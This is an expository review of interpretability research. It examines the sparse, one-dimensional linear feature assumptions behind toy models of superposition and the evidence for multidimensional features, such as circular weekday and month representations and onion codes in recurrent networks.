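# Challenges to the sparse linear feature assumptions behind toy models of superposition

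## The original toy model and the assumptions it rests on

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a trained neural network by breaking it into parts that people can understand one at a time. The neuron is the natural candidate for such a part. For each input, every neuron in a layer produces a number called its activation, and together these numbers form a vector in the layer's activation space, which has one dimension per neuron. The residual stream of a transformer, the running vector to which each layer adds its output, also has an activation space, with coordinates in place of neurons. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents in activation space, such as the presence of a curve in a picture or the mention of a particular person in a sentence.

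If every neuron stood for one feature, interpretability would largely consist of labelling neurons. Some neurons do stand for one feature, such as the curve detectors in the early layers of the image classifier InceptionV1. Many others are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated features. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes an InceptionV1 neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

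The best-known explanation, superposition, is that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. The overlap does little harm because most features are absent from most inputs. Arora and colleagues had already suggested that the vector for a word with several senses might be a superposition of the vectors for each sense. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated superposition directly in very small networks trained on artificial data. Much of the later work on language models adopted this paper's picture of features, including several assumptions that the toy experiments built in and did not test.

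### Features as directions

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that activations are sums of features, each written along its own fixed direction and scaled by its strength. If the features have strengths x₁, x₂ and so on, and directions W₁, W₂ and so on, the activation vector is

x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …

The standard illustration comes from word embeddings, the vectors that represent words in a language model. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result close to the vector for "queen", as if gender and royalty each had a direction. The hypothesis concerns only the step from features to activations. Whether a picture contains a dog is a highly nonlinear function of its pixels, and a network may need many layers to compute it, but according to the hypothesis the result then lies along a line.

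A feature is harder to define. Elhage and colleagues first considered calling any function of the input a feature, but this would include arbitrary mixtures such as "cat plus car". They also considered counting only properties that humans understand, but this would exclude properties that a protein-folding network might discover before chemists do. They settled on properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They acknowledged that this definition is slightly circular and advised against committing to any definition early.

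"Toy Models of Superposition" bases its case for linear features partly on examples such as word vectors and partly on what is easy for a network to compute. A neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, so its output grows as the input more closely matches the pattern in its weights. The next layer also starts with weighted sums, so it can pick out a feature in one step if the feature lies along a direction, whereas a nonlinear format would take extra layers to decode. Linear formats may also help a network generalise to inputs far from its training examples. These arguments make linear features a likely default, but a network may still use another format where it serves the task better.

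The hypothesis has also survived an apparent counterexample. Martin Wattenberg, who co-wrote the 2022 paper, and other colleagues studied a transformer trained to predict moves in random legal games of Othello. They trained probes, small classifiers that take the network's activations as input, to recover the state of each square. A probe with a hidden layer succeeded, and editing the activations until the probe gave a different board changed the network's moves to match. Linear probes failed, so the network seemed to use a feature that it did not store linearly. Chris Olah, another co-author of the 2022 paper, predicted that the board would prove linear under a different choice of features, and Neel Nanda found one. The network plays both sides, and it encodes whether a piece belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, whereas the earlier probes had looked for black or white.

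In a comment that Elhage and colleagues later published with their 2022 paper, Nanda counts this as good evidence because the prediction ran against the data available when Olah made it, which seems right. But changing the list of features saved the hypothesis, and Elhage and colleagues concede that whether a representation is linear depends on what one takes the features to be. A failed linear probe therefore refutes the hypothesis only for the features its designer had in mind.

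### The model, its data and its loss

The toy model isolates one question: can a network squeeze many features into a few dimensions and get them back? The input x is a list of n numbers, each the strength of one feature. It stands for the activations of an imagined larger network in which every feature has a neuron to itself. A matrix W maps x to a hidden vector with only m dimensions, h = Wx, so that column Wᵢ of the matrix is the direction of feature i. The same matrix, transposed, maps the hidden vector back:

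x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Here b is a learned bias for each output, and ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises the squared error of the reconstruction, with a weight Iᵢ for the importance of each feature:

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

The data are synthetic. Each feature is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. In the basic experiments, all features have the same S and are independent of one another.

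Without the ReLU, such a network does best by keeping the m most important features and discarding the others, much as principal component analysis would. With the ReLU, the outcome depends on sparsity. Elhage and colleagues show this with five features and two hidden dimensions. On dense data, the trained network represents the two most important features at right angles to each other and drops the other three. At 80% sparsity, it represents four features as two antipodal pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% sparsity, it represents all five features, arranged as a pentagon.

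A simplified form of the loss explains the sequence. For the linear network, the loss behaves like

Σᵢ Iᵢ (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ (Wⱼ·Wᵢ)²

The first sum falls as the network represents more features at full length. The second penalizes interference, which is what other active features add to a feature's readout when their directions overlap. In a linear network this penalty always cancels the gain from an extra feature. The ReLU changes the second sum. When only feature i is active, at strength 1, the interference on feature j becomes ReLU(Wⱼ·Wᵢ + bⱼ)², which is zero whenever the overlap is negative. Opposite directions therefore add no loss as long as only one feature of the pair is active, which is why antipodal pairs appear first. A negative bias also cancels small positive overlaps, and the pentagon relies on this.

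Larger versions of the model behave similarly. With 400 equally important features and 30 hidden dimensions, the features settle into antipodal pairs, triangles, tetrahedra and other regular shapes as sparsity changes, with sudden jumps between them. Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI independently reproduced many of the main results, so the toy model's behaviour is not in dispute. However, Redwood's researchers found that the boundaries between regimes look quite different under other activation functions, and "Toy Models of Superposition" itself suggests that the neat shapes may be partly peculiar to its set-up.

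### The pentagon, worked through

In an idealised version of the pentagon, the five feature vectors have length 1, each is 72 degrees from its neighbours, and every output has a bias of −0.309. The overlap between two vectors is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0.309 for neighbours and −0.809 for vectors two steps apart.

Suppose one feature is active at strength 1. The bias lowers its readout to 1 − 0.309 = 0.691, below its true strength. Each neighbour receives 0.309 of interference, which the bias cancels exactly, leaving zero. The two features on the far side receive −0.809, which the bias makes more negative and the ReLU sets to zero.

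When two neighbours are active together, interference improves the reconstruction. Each adds 0.309 to the other's readout and the bias subtracts 0.309, so both outputs are exactly 1. The other three outputs stay at zero.

The model reconstructs two active features much less accurately when they are not neighbours. Each has a readout of 1 − 0.809 − 0.309 = −0.118, which the ReLU turns into zero. The absent feature between them receives 0.309 from each and loses 0.309 to the bias, leaving 0.309 as the only nonzero output.

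How well the pentagon works therefore depends on how often such collisions occur, which sparsity determines. If each of the five features is active with probability p, independently of the others, and always at strength 1, we can calculate each arrangement's average squared error by summing over the 32 possible combinations of active and inactive features. In the table, all features are equally important, and the output for any dropped feature is set to its average value.

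| Probability that a feature is active | Two orthogonal features, three dropped | Two antipodal pairs, one dropped | Pentagon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.47 |
| 0.2 | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.37 |
| 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.12 |

Even this crude calculation reproduces the order seen in trained networks. Orthogonal features have the lowest loss on dense data, antipodal pairs at 80% sparsity and the pentagon, narrowly, at 90%. The share of inputs with two or more active features falls from about 81% at p = 0.5 to about 8% at p = 0.1 and roughly one in a thousand at p = 0.01. Elhage and colleagues note that the vectors in trained pentagons are not exactly length 1, because the weights change to compensate for the strength that the bias removes. Longer vectors can correct the output of 0.691, but they cannot recover non-neighbouring pairs as long as the bias still cancels the interference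 between neighbours.

The example also shows that reconstruction depends on which features tend to occur together, as well as on how many are active on average. The network reconstructs two active features perfectly if they are neighbours, but loses both if they are not. When features are independent, every pair is equally likely, so a network gains nothing by making particular features neighbours.

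### Superposition and polysemantic neurons

Superposition is a property of feature directions, while polysemanticity is a property of neurons, though the two are easily confused. In superposition, there are more features than dimensions, so the feature directions cannot all be orthogonal. Neurons are just the particular axes along which someone happens to measure the activations.

Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. Suppose a layer of two neurons represents one feature along (1, 1) and another along (1, −1). Each neuron responds to both features, so both neurons are polysemantic, but the directions are at right angles, so a linear readout recovers each feature without interference. Rotating the directions by 45 degrees would give each feature its own neuron. Superposition can also occur where there are no neurons to be polysemantic, as in word embeddings, whose axes have no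 special meaning. Elhage and colleagues call a basis privileged when the architecture makes its axes special, usually because an activation function acts on each coordinate separately. It is reasonable to expect features to line up with neurons only in a privileged basis, so their failure to do so needs an explanation only in that case.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a more recent survey of the field, gives a stricter definition of superposition, based entirely on the feature directions. The directions must overlap, and a single decoder of a stated kind must recover every feature to a stated accuracy. How well the features can be recovered depends heavily on the kind of decoder. For two very sparse features sharing one dimension, a ReLU decoder recovers almost all the variance of both, while any linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's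 variance unexplained. A claim that a network holds a certain number of features in superposition is therefore incomplete without some account of how later layers recover them.

### Which assumptions the evidence supported

The toy model and the accompanying superposition hypothesis combine six assumptions: activations decompose into features, each feature has one direction, features add, features are sparse, features are close to independent, and neurons are polysemantic because there are too few of them for each feature to have its own. The 2022 paper supports these assumptions to very different degrees.

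Elhage and colleagues relied most heavily on the assumption of decomposition, which they define as the requirement that the meaning of one feature should not depend on the values of the others. They expected it to hold widely, partly because researchers keep finding interpretable neurons and directions, often the same ones in different networks. They also argued that interpretability needs decomposition, because nobody can hold a whole high-dimensional space in mind at once. That second argument is a reason to hope for decomposition, but it is not evidence that networks have it. A year later, Bricken and colleagues were more cautious. They took no position on whether networks are really made of features or whether features are a convenient description, though the recurrence of similar features across models inclined them towards the former.

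For the assumption that each feature has one direction, the authors offered the arguments from efficiency and the examples already described. They also drew attention to its limits. They referred readers who think of features as multidimensional manifolds, meaning curved surfaces or their higher-dimensional equivalents, to an appendix entitled "What about Multidimensional Features?", so the difficulty was on the table from the start. Another appendix asks what a network would do if it stored information nonlinearly, and gives a scheme for packing two numbers x and y, both between 0 and 1, into one number t:

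t = (⌊Zx⌋ + y) / Z

The brackets round Zx down to a whole number. With Z = 10, x = 0.37 and y = 0.52, t is 0.352. The first decimal place holds x to one digit, and the remaining places hold y. On dense data, an approximate version of this scheme beats linear compression even with Z as small as 3. The authors still doubted that networks use such codes widely, because gradient descent may not find them easily and the network must unpack the numbers before computing with them. They also estimated that the packing and unpacking would take at least 36 neurons to be worthwhile in this example. They called their doubt an intuition and listed nonlinear representation among their open questions.

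"Toy Models of Superposition" does not separately defend the assumption that features add. The paper includes it in the definition of a linear representation and builds it into the toy model through the equation h = Wx, so no result from the model could count against it. It belongs on the list separately because it can hold when the one-direction assumption fails. A network could represent a feature with a plane instead of a line and still add that feature's contribution to those of other features.

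The sparsity assumption has better support. Most positions in an image contain no dog's head, and most words in a text do not refer to Martin Luther King. "Toy Models of Superposition" also points to a pattern in InceptionV1, where polysemantic neurons become more common in later layers. Later layers detect more complex and presumably rarer things, so the toy model would predict this trend. The paper makes all features equally sparse purely for convenience, and does the same in drawing their strengths from a uniform distribution, a choice it describes as arbitrary.

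*Toy Models of Superposition* assumes that features are independent in its synthetic data, but not in real data, where eyes and fur, for example, appear in the same pictures. The paper states that correlations seem essential to understanding superposition in real networks, and it reports initial experiments in which correlated features produced different arrangements from independent ones. Most of its theory is still based on the independent case because that case is much simpler to analyse.

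The last assumption is the original superposition hypothesis, that neurons become polysemantic because a network has too few of them to represent its features separately. *Toy Models of Superposition* presented this as one possible explanation. Its best evidence came from a network with a hidden layer of ReLU neurons that had to compute the absolute value of each feature. Doing this cleanly takes two neurons per feature, one for positive values and one for negative values. With 100 features and 40 neurons, each neuron served one feature on dense data, and more neurons became polysemantic as sparsity rose. With three features and six neurons, exactly enough, training produced the clean solution. These results show convincingly that a shortage of neurons can produce polysemanticity when features are sparse, but one small network with just enough neurons is thin evidence that a shortage is necessary.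 Bricken and colleagues later reported that neurons can be polysemantic without superposition.

"Toy Models of Superposition" says it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks." It describes superposition and the mixture of clean and polysemantic neurons as likely to carry over, but expresses much less confidence about the geometry and the course of training.

### From the toy model to sparse autoencoders

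If this picture is roughly right, the activations of a layer in a real network would be sparse sums of many unknown directions, and finding those directions would be a way to interpret the network. This is a familiar mathematical problem called dictionary learning, and the sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a simple method for attempting it. An SAE is a separate small network trained on activations collected from the network under study. Its encoder turns an activation vector a into a long list of strengths, f = ReLU(Wₑ(a − b_d) + bₑ), one for each latent, or learned unit of the SAE. Its decoder rebuilds the activation as b_d + Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ, where dᵢ is the unit-length dictionary direction of latent i. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus an L1 penalty, λ Σᵢ fᵢ, on the total strength of the latents. The penalty keeps most latents at zero on any given input, and λ sets the balance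 between accuracy and sparsity.

Bricken and colleagues applied the method to a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons in its middle layer. They trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on 8 billion activation vectors and found the latents considerably easier to interpret than the neurons. They preferred the SAE to more powerful dictionary-learning algorithms partly because a stronger algorithm might extract features that the network itself cannot access. In an earlier trial, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge had tested an SAE on artificial data made from sparse combinations of known directions. It recovered the directions almost perfectly, but their first attempt on a small language model was inconclusive.

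The artificial data in that trial was built to satisfy the toy model's assumptions. A language model's activations may not satisfy them, and training an SAE on them would not show this, because the SAE's decoder can only produce sums of fixed directions. If a feature occupied a plane or a curve, the SAE would still approximate it with a set of directions, and the reconstruction error might be small. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that features are one-dimensional. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) notes that work with SAEs had started by assuming linear features in superposition, and that comparatively few researchers had looked for multidimensional features in language models.

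## Features that need more than one dimension

Suppose a network stores the days of the week around a circle in its activation space. Two coordinates, x and y, locate any point on the circle, so someone who holds that all features are one-dimensional could count x and y as two features, each with its own direction. *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) proposes a definition to determine when this description fails.

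### Reducible and irreducible features

Engels and colleagues define a feature as a function that maps some of a model's possible inputs to points in a space of d_f dimensions. The feature is active only on those inputs. For instance, a function that maps each number word to its value is a one-dimensional feature active only on number words. Some inputs are more common than others, so the points have a probability distribution, and the rest of the definition concerns only the shape of that distribution.

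A feature is reducible if we can rotate and shift its points so that their coordinates split into two groups, a and b, that satisfy at least one of these conditions:

- The distribution is separable, meaning that a and b are statistically independent: p(a, b) = p(a)p(b).
- The distribution is a mixture, meaning that it consists of two parts that do not overlap, and that b is always zero in one of them, which therefore has fewer dimensions.

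A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift can make it separable or a mixture. The separability condition rules out properties that often occur together but describe different things, and the mixture condition rules out properties that share a space but are never active at the same time.

Dog breed is a simple example of a mixture. Suppose a network gives each of ten breeds its own coordinate, which is 1 for that breed and 0 for the others. When the dog is a poodle, the other nine coordinates are 0, so we can split poodles off as a separate feature, and then do the same for each remaining breed.

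Engels and colleagues offer latitude and longitude as a possible example of a separable feature. The two numbers always occur together, but if they are independent, they count as two features. For real places, they are only roughly independent. At 45 degrees south, almost all the land is in Patagonia or New Zealand, so a town's latitude narrows its longitude a good deal.

Correlation alone does not make a feature irreducible. A Gaussian cloud, the bell curve in several dimensions, is always separable, however strongly its coordinates are correlated. Rotating the axes to line up with the cloud's long and short directions removes the correlation, and uncorrelated coordinates of a Gaussian are also independent. If people's heights and weights formed such a cloud, they could be separated under this definition into something like overall size and build.

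By contrast, points spread evenly around a circle of radius 1 form an irreducible feature. Their x and y coordinates are uncorrelated but not independent, because x² + y² = 1. For example, when x is 1, y must be 0. Rotating the circle leaves it unchanged, so rotation can't make the coordinates independent. The circle is not a mixture either, because a straight line meets it in at most two points, which have zero probability.

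Seven exact points on a circle are not an irreducible feature under the strict definition. If the points are equally common, a line through one of them holds a seventh of the probability, which makes the distribution a mixture. The same is true of any finite set of points. In the weekday circles that Engels and colleagues found in language models, the points cluster around the corners of a heptagon. Only the scatter around each corner keeps the strict definition from ruling out their own best examples.

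### Measuring reducibility by degree

Real activations rarely satisfy either condition exactly, so Engels and colleagues replaced the two yes-or-no conditions with two scores. The separability index is

S(f) = min I(a; b)

where I is the mutual information, the number of bits that knowing a gives about b, and the minimum is over all the allowed rotations and splits. It is zero for a separable feature. For points in a plane, they tried 1,000 angles and estimated the mutual information at each one by counting points in a 40-by-40 grid.

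The ε-mixture index is the largest share of the points that fits into a thin strip:

M_ε(f) = max P( |v·f + c| < ε √E[(v·f + c)²] )

Here v sets the strip's orientation, c sets its position, and ε sets its width as a small fraction of the typical distance between the points and the strip's centre line. Engels and colleagues used ε = 0.1 when they ranked features in GPT-2. A high score means the feature is often close to zero along some direction, as a mixture would be.

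With ε = 0.1, the mixture index is 0.90 for ten equally common breeds, since any one breed's coordinate is zero for the other nine. It is about 0.29 for seven equally common points at the corners of a heptagon, 0.22 for points spread evenly around a circle and 0.08 for a Gaussian cloud. The Gaussian has the lowest index although it is reducible, so the mixture index is useful only together with the separability index.

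Neither index has a cutoff. Engels and colleagues describe one artificial distribution with a mixture index of 18% as unlikely to be a mixture, and another with 26% as likely to be one. The perfect circle's index is between these two values, and the perfect heptagon's is just above both. The indices are therefore better for ranking candidates, which is how the paper mostly uses them, than for deciding whether a particular feature is irreducible.

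### Superposition with planes instead of lines

If some features are irreducible, the superposition hypothesis must be revised to include them. Engels and colleagues paraphrase the original hypothesis and then state their own version. Both assume that there are many more sparse features than the d dimensions of the activation space.

| | One-dimensional hypothesis | Multidimensional hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
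| Activation vector | Σᵢ vᵢfᵢ | Σᵢ Vᵢfᵢ |
| Value of a feature | A single number | A point in a few dimensions, with an irreducible distribution |
| Location of a feature | Along the vector vᵢ | In the subspace spanned by the columns of the matrix Vᵢ |
| Overlap | Every two vectors are δ-orthogonal | Every two subspaces are δ-orthogonal |
| Independence | No requirement | Any set of features is independent on the inputs where all of them are active |

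Two subspaces are δ-orthogonal if the dot product of any unit vector in one with any unit vector in the other is at most δ in absolute value. For δ = 0.1, every line in one plane must be at least 84 degrees from every line in the other. Two planes that share a line are not δ-orthogonal for any δ below 1. The toy model's antipodal pairs also fail this condition because their dot product is −1, which suggests that it suits large activation spaces better than tiny ones.

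Planes take up more room than lines, but not enough to rule out superposition. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma implies that the number of δ-orthogonal vectors that fit into d dimensions grows exponentially with d. Engels and colleagues build subspaces by grouping such vectors. If each group has at most k vectors, the overlap between any two groups' subspaces is at most δk/(1 − δk). For pairs of vectors with δ = 0.01, this bound is about 0.02, so the planes are still almost orthogonal.

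For a fixed δ, this construction gives at least

(1/k) exp(C d δ² / k²)

subspaces, where C is a constant. The number is still exponential in d, but the exponent shrinks with the square of k. Their upper bound is much higher, so the true cost of extra dimensions is unknown. If the lower bound is close to the truth, a network has a strong incentive to fit each feature into as few dimensions as possible.

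Engels and colleagues call their multidimensional hypothesis a stricter version of the one-dimensional one, which is true in a narrow sense. Any activations that satisfy the multidimensional hypothesis also satisfy the one-dimensional one, because choosing perpendicular axes within each subspace and calling each coordinate a feature leaves the sum unchanged and the vectors nearly orthogonal. The multidimensional hypothesis also requires irreducibility and independence.

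But this argument works only if any number in the sum can count as a one-dimensional feature. Elhage and colleagues set a stricter requirement, decomposition, under which a feature's meaning should not depend on the values of other features. The x-coordinate of a weekday circle does not meet it. If Monday is at x = 1, Tuesday and Sunday have the same x and differ only in y. Treating each weekday as a feature avoids this problem, but the directions of neighbouring days then overlap by 0.62, which is far from orthogonal. If one-dimensional features have to be both meaningful and nearly orthogonal, the new hypothesis is looser in that it allows something the old one excluded.

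The independence requirement applies only to inputs on which all the features are active. Two features can therefore occur together far more often than by chance, but their values must be unrelated when both are active. If the values are related, the natural way to save the hypothesis is to merge the two features into one larger feature.

### Two meanings of "linear"

The 2024 paper's title started an argument about terminology. Chris Olah replied with "What is a Linear Representation? What is a Multidimensional Feature?", a note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). He conceded that the definition in "Toy Models of Superposition" had conflated the claim that features are one-dimensional with the claim that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense. He also admitted that the appendix on multidimensional features promised in 2022 had never appeared.

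Olah's mathematical sense of "linear" has two requirements, composition as addition and intensity as scaling. A network combines features by adding their vectors, and it changes a feature's strength by scaling its vector, which leaves the feature's meaning unchanged. A circle around the origin can meet both requirements. If the circle represents the days of the week, each day lies on a ray from the origin. Moving along the ray changes how strongly the network represents that day, while moving around the circle changes the day. The circle shrinks to a point as the intensity falls to zero. The GPT-2 circles seem to fit this description, since Engels and colleagues found that their radius tracks an intensity direction and that the overall shape is closer to a cone.

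The rays also explain why evidence from linear probes remains valid under the new definition. A probe for Tuesday detects one fixed meaning, which has a single direction even if that direction belongs to a circle. The Othello result, for example, supports linearity in the mathematical sense whether or not every feature in the network is one-dimensional. But the probe cannot show whether the direction is a separate feature or one of infinitely many rays on a continuous shape. Olah suggested that continuity would favour the single multidimensional feature, for instance if a model placed midnight on Tuesday between Tuesday and Wednesday.

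He considered mathematical linearity much more important than the other claim. He argued that most interpretability work could adapt to multidimensional features with little change, but that if mathematical linearity failed, researchers would have to go "back to the drawing board", starting with how to interpret a network's weights. Engels and colleagues accepted the distinction. In a later footnote, they describe their features as linear in that each lies in a low-dimensional linear subspace, and nonlinear only in that the subspace has more than one dimension. They later retitled the paper *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*.

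The agreement is slightly less complete than it seems, because lying in a low-dimensional subspace is a weaker condition than Olah's. A network could store a year as a distance along a line, with 1950 at one point and 1980 further out. The line is a one-dimensional linear subspace, but stretching the vector would change the year rather than how strongly the network represents it.

Olah also considered a third requirement, that a linear function can recover a feature's intensity up to some noise, but was unsure whether it belonged in the definition. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng treat it as a separate claim in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*. They distinguish linear representation, where the network embeds features linearly in its activations, from linear accessibility, where a linear decoder can recover them, and a representation may have the first property without the second.

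### Onion representations

*Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) reports a case that is nonlinear in the stronger sense. It studies gated recurrent units (GRUs), networks that read a sequence one token at a time and store all their memory of it in a single hidden vector. At each step, numbers called gates control how much of each coordinate the network overwrites. The GRUs had to read up to nine random tokens from a set of 30 and then repeat them in order. GRUs with 48 hidden dimensions repeated 95% of the test sequences without error, those with 64 repeated 97%, and larger ones were essentially perfect.

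Csordás and colleagues first looked for a separate linear subspace for each position in the sequence. They trained a rotation of the hidden vector and an assignment of the rotated coordinates to positions. They then copied the coordinates for chosen positions from one sequence's hidden vector into another's and checked whether the output changed exactly as predicted. When this failed on smaller networks, they repeated the search with a subspace for each pair of neighbouring tokens, which also failed on the smallest networks.

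The gates suggested another explanation. In a large network, they closed abruptly and at different times, so that different coordinates stored different positions. In a small one, they all closed gradually together. Each new token therefore entered the hidden vector at a smaller scale than the one before. In a simplified version with three tokens A, B and C, the hidden vector would be

h = A + 0.1B + 0.01C

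The largest term is A, so the network outputs A first. It then receives A as the next input, so it can subtract A and leave B as the largest term, and so on. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because the network peels off one layer at a time.

They tested the idea by editing the hidden vector. To replace one token with another at position j, they added the difference between the two tokens' learned vectors, scaled by a learned factor that depends mainly on an exponential in j. The table gives the accuracy of each kind of edit.

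| Hidden dimensions | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace for each position | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| Subspace for each pair of neighbouring tokens | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Onion edit | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

The onion edit also works on the large networks, which do have a linear subspace for each position, so its success alone does not prove that a network uses an onion representation. Csordás and colleagues think the edit works there because it can imitate the large networks' gating closely enough. The evidence that the small networks use an onion representation therefore depends heavily on the failure to find linear subspaces in them, which may be the fault of the search method. To check this, the researchers trained networks of the same small sizes that did not receive their own outputs as inputs, and the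 same method did find linear subspaces in those. They also trained probes to read the whole sequence from the hidden vector at once. Both linear probes and probes with a hidden layer failed on the 64-dimensional networks, while a probe that removed the tokens one by one succeeded almost perfectly. Together these checks make the onion account convincing for the small networks.

Onion representations still build the hidden vector as a sum, but they break the assumption that scaling a feature's vector changes only its intensity. Shrinking 0.1B to 0.01B changes "B in second place" to "B in third place" rather than making B weaker. In Garg, Kleinberg and Peng's terms, this looks like a failure of linear accessibility. The network adds a fixed vector for each token in each position, but the vectors for one token in different positions point the same way, so no linear decoder can separate them.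 The scheme closely resembles the digit-packing code in "Toy Models of Superposition", and here gradient descent did find such a code when dimensions were scarce. Thirty tokens in nine positions make 270 combinations, far more than 64 dimensions can hold at right angles, whereas an onion needs only 30 directions.

The result is weak evidence about transformers. An onion works only for memories that the network reads back in a fixed order, and a transformer has less need for one because its attention layers can access earlier tokens directly. Even among the GRUs that Csordás and colleagues tested, the two smallest sizes were the only ones in which they found no solution other than the onion. They argue that large language models may face similar pressure because they fit an enormous number of features into a relatively small residual stream. That is possible, but they did not test transformers.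 They did refute the strong claim that every network represents everything linearly.

### A statistical definition and what the model uses

The definition of an irreducible feature depends only on how the points are distributed, whereas the interventions on GRUs tested how the networks use their hidden vectors. A circle is therefore irreducible even if later layers read its x and y coordinates separately and never combine them. Conversely, latitude and longitude are reducible if they are independent, even though a model has to use them together to estimate the distance between two cities. Points spread evenly over a square are separable, but points spread evenly over a disc are not, even if later layers process both in the same way.

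Whether a feature counts as needing more than one dimension may also depend on the text. Even with the same model, place names from all over the world give a different distribution of latitude and longitude than place names from a single country whose coast runs diagonally.

Engels and colleagues acknowledge, among other limitations, that their definitions are "purely statistical and not intervention based", and that relaxing them for real data produced a degree of reducibility that may be subjective. They describe their evidence for the multidimensional superposition hypothesis as preliminary and say that the hypothesis may not be the best description of how models represent things.

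An appendix to Engels and colleagues' paper sketches an alternative definition based on how the model uses its activations. For a chosen set of prompts, researchers replace the part of one prompt's activation that lies in a given subspace with the corresponding part from another prompt. If the model's answer always changes to the answer for the other prompt, the subspace carries everything the task requires. If the smallest such subspace has more than one dimension, the representation is multidimensional for that task. Engels and colleagues did not adopt this as their main definition because it requires a particular set of prompts and so cannot support an open-ended search for unknown features. It also makes dimensionality relative to the task. A model might need only one dimension to tell weekdays from weekends but two to work out which day comes four days after Friday. They therefore used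 the statistical indices to find candidates, then separately tested whether models use the weekday and month circles by editing them during calendar arithmetic.

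## Circular representations of weekdays and months

The weekday circle has become the standard example of a multidimensional feature in language models, but discussions of it often conflate three claims that need different evidence. The first is that the activations for the seven days lie on a circle in calendar order. The second is that the model uses this circle to compute, for instance, which day comes three days after Friday. The third is that points on the circle between the days also have meaning, so that a point between Monday and Tuesday might represent late Monday. A model could arrange the days in a circle without using it for arithmetic. It could also compute with only the seven points on the circle and never use the arcs between them.

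### Finding the circles

Engels and colleagues found the circles by searching through the latents of SAEs. An SAE can only add up fixed directions, so no single latent can represent a circle. Two latents could span the circle's plane, but both would have to be active for almost every point, which the sparsity penalty discourages. They reasoned that the SAE would instead learn many latents pointing to different places around the circle, with neighbouring latents pointing in similar directions.

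They therefore grouped latents by the cosine similarity of their directions. In the simplest version, they linked any two latents whose similarity exceeded a threshold and treated each connected group as a cluster. They then rebuilt the model's activations using only one cluster at a time and examined the resulting points along their principal components, the directions in which the points vary most.

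In GPT-2, this method found separate circles for the days of the week, the months of the year and the years of the twentieth century, with the items on each circle in the right order. In Mistral 7B, a larger model, it found circles for the weekdays and months.

To test their indices, Engels and colleagues scored 1,000 GPT-2 clusters by multiplying the separability index by one minus the mixture index. The weekdays came 9th, the months 28th and the years 15th. They had already picked out these three clusters by eye, so the indices agreed with human judgement but did not discover the clusters. With another way of combining the indices, the weekdays and years barely moved, but the months fell to 105th. Engels and colleagues could not say why they found so few other interpretable clusters. They may have failed to recognise some, their clustering may have missed some, or few may exist.

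The claim that the representations are circular is secure, at least for weekdays, because the circle is easy to reproduce. In *Spokes, Not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) averaged the activations for each day in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-2 XL. In all three models, the shortest round trip through the seven averages visited the days in calendar order. There are 360 possible round trips, so this result is very unlikely to be chance.

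### Editing the circle during calendar arithmetic

To find out whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues gave them prompts such as "Let's do some day of the week math. Two days from Monday is", covering every combination of starting day and a duration of one to seven days. They did the same for months, with durations of one to twelve. They counted an answer as correct if, among all the days or months, the right one had the highest logit (the score a model gives each possible next token).

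| Model | Weekday problems correct, of 49 | Month problems correct, of 144 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |
| Expected from guessing | 7 | 12 |

GPT-2 has the circles but does no better than guessing, so having the circles is not enough for a model to calculate with them. The two larger models can do the task, but both fail when the same kind of problem is written as plain modular arithmetic, such as 5 + 3 (mod 7).

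Engels and colleagues then edited the circle in the two larger models. For weekdays, the procedure was as follows:

1. They collected the activations at the weekday token in one layer and kept only the top five principal components.
2. They fitted a circular probe, a linear map from these five numbers to two. The map had to send day number a as close as possible to the point (cos(2πa/7), sin(2πa/7)).
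3. They took a prompt about one day, say Monday, and chose another day, say Friday. In the plane that the probe had found, they replaced Monday's point with Friday's ideal point on the circle.
4. They replaced everything outside that plane with its average over all the prompts, so that no other trace of Monday could reach later layers from that token.
5. They ran the rest of the model and compared the logit of the original answer with that of the new one. For "Two days from Monday", these are Wednesday and Sunday.

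The edit uses only the label "Friday" and the ideal circle, not activations from Friday prompts, so it tests whether the circle is enough for later layers to determine the day.

For comparison, Engels and colleagues copied the whole activation from a prompt about the other day, copied only its top five components, or replaced the whole activation with the average. In the early layers, editing the circle worked almost as well as copying the whole activation, especially for weekdays. It usually worked better than copying five components, but that comparison is not quite fair because the five-component edit keeps the rest of the original activation, which can still indicate Monday. The circular edit stops working at around layers 15 to 17, when the model copies the day to the final token of the prompt.

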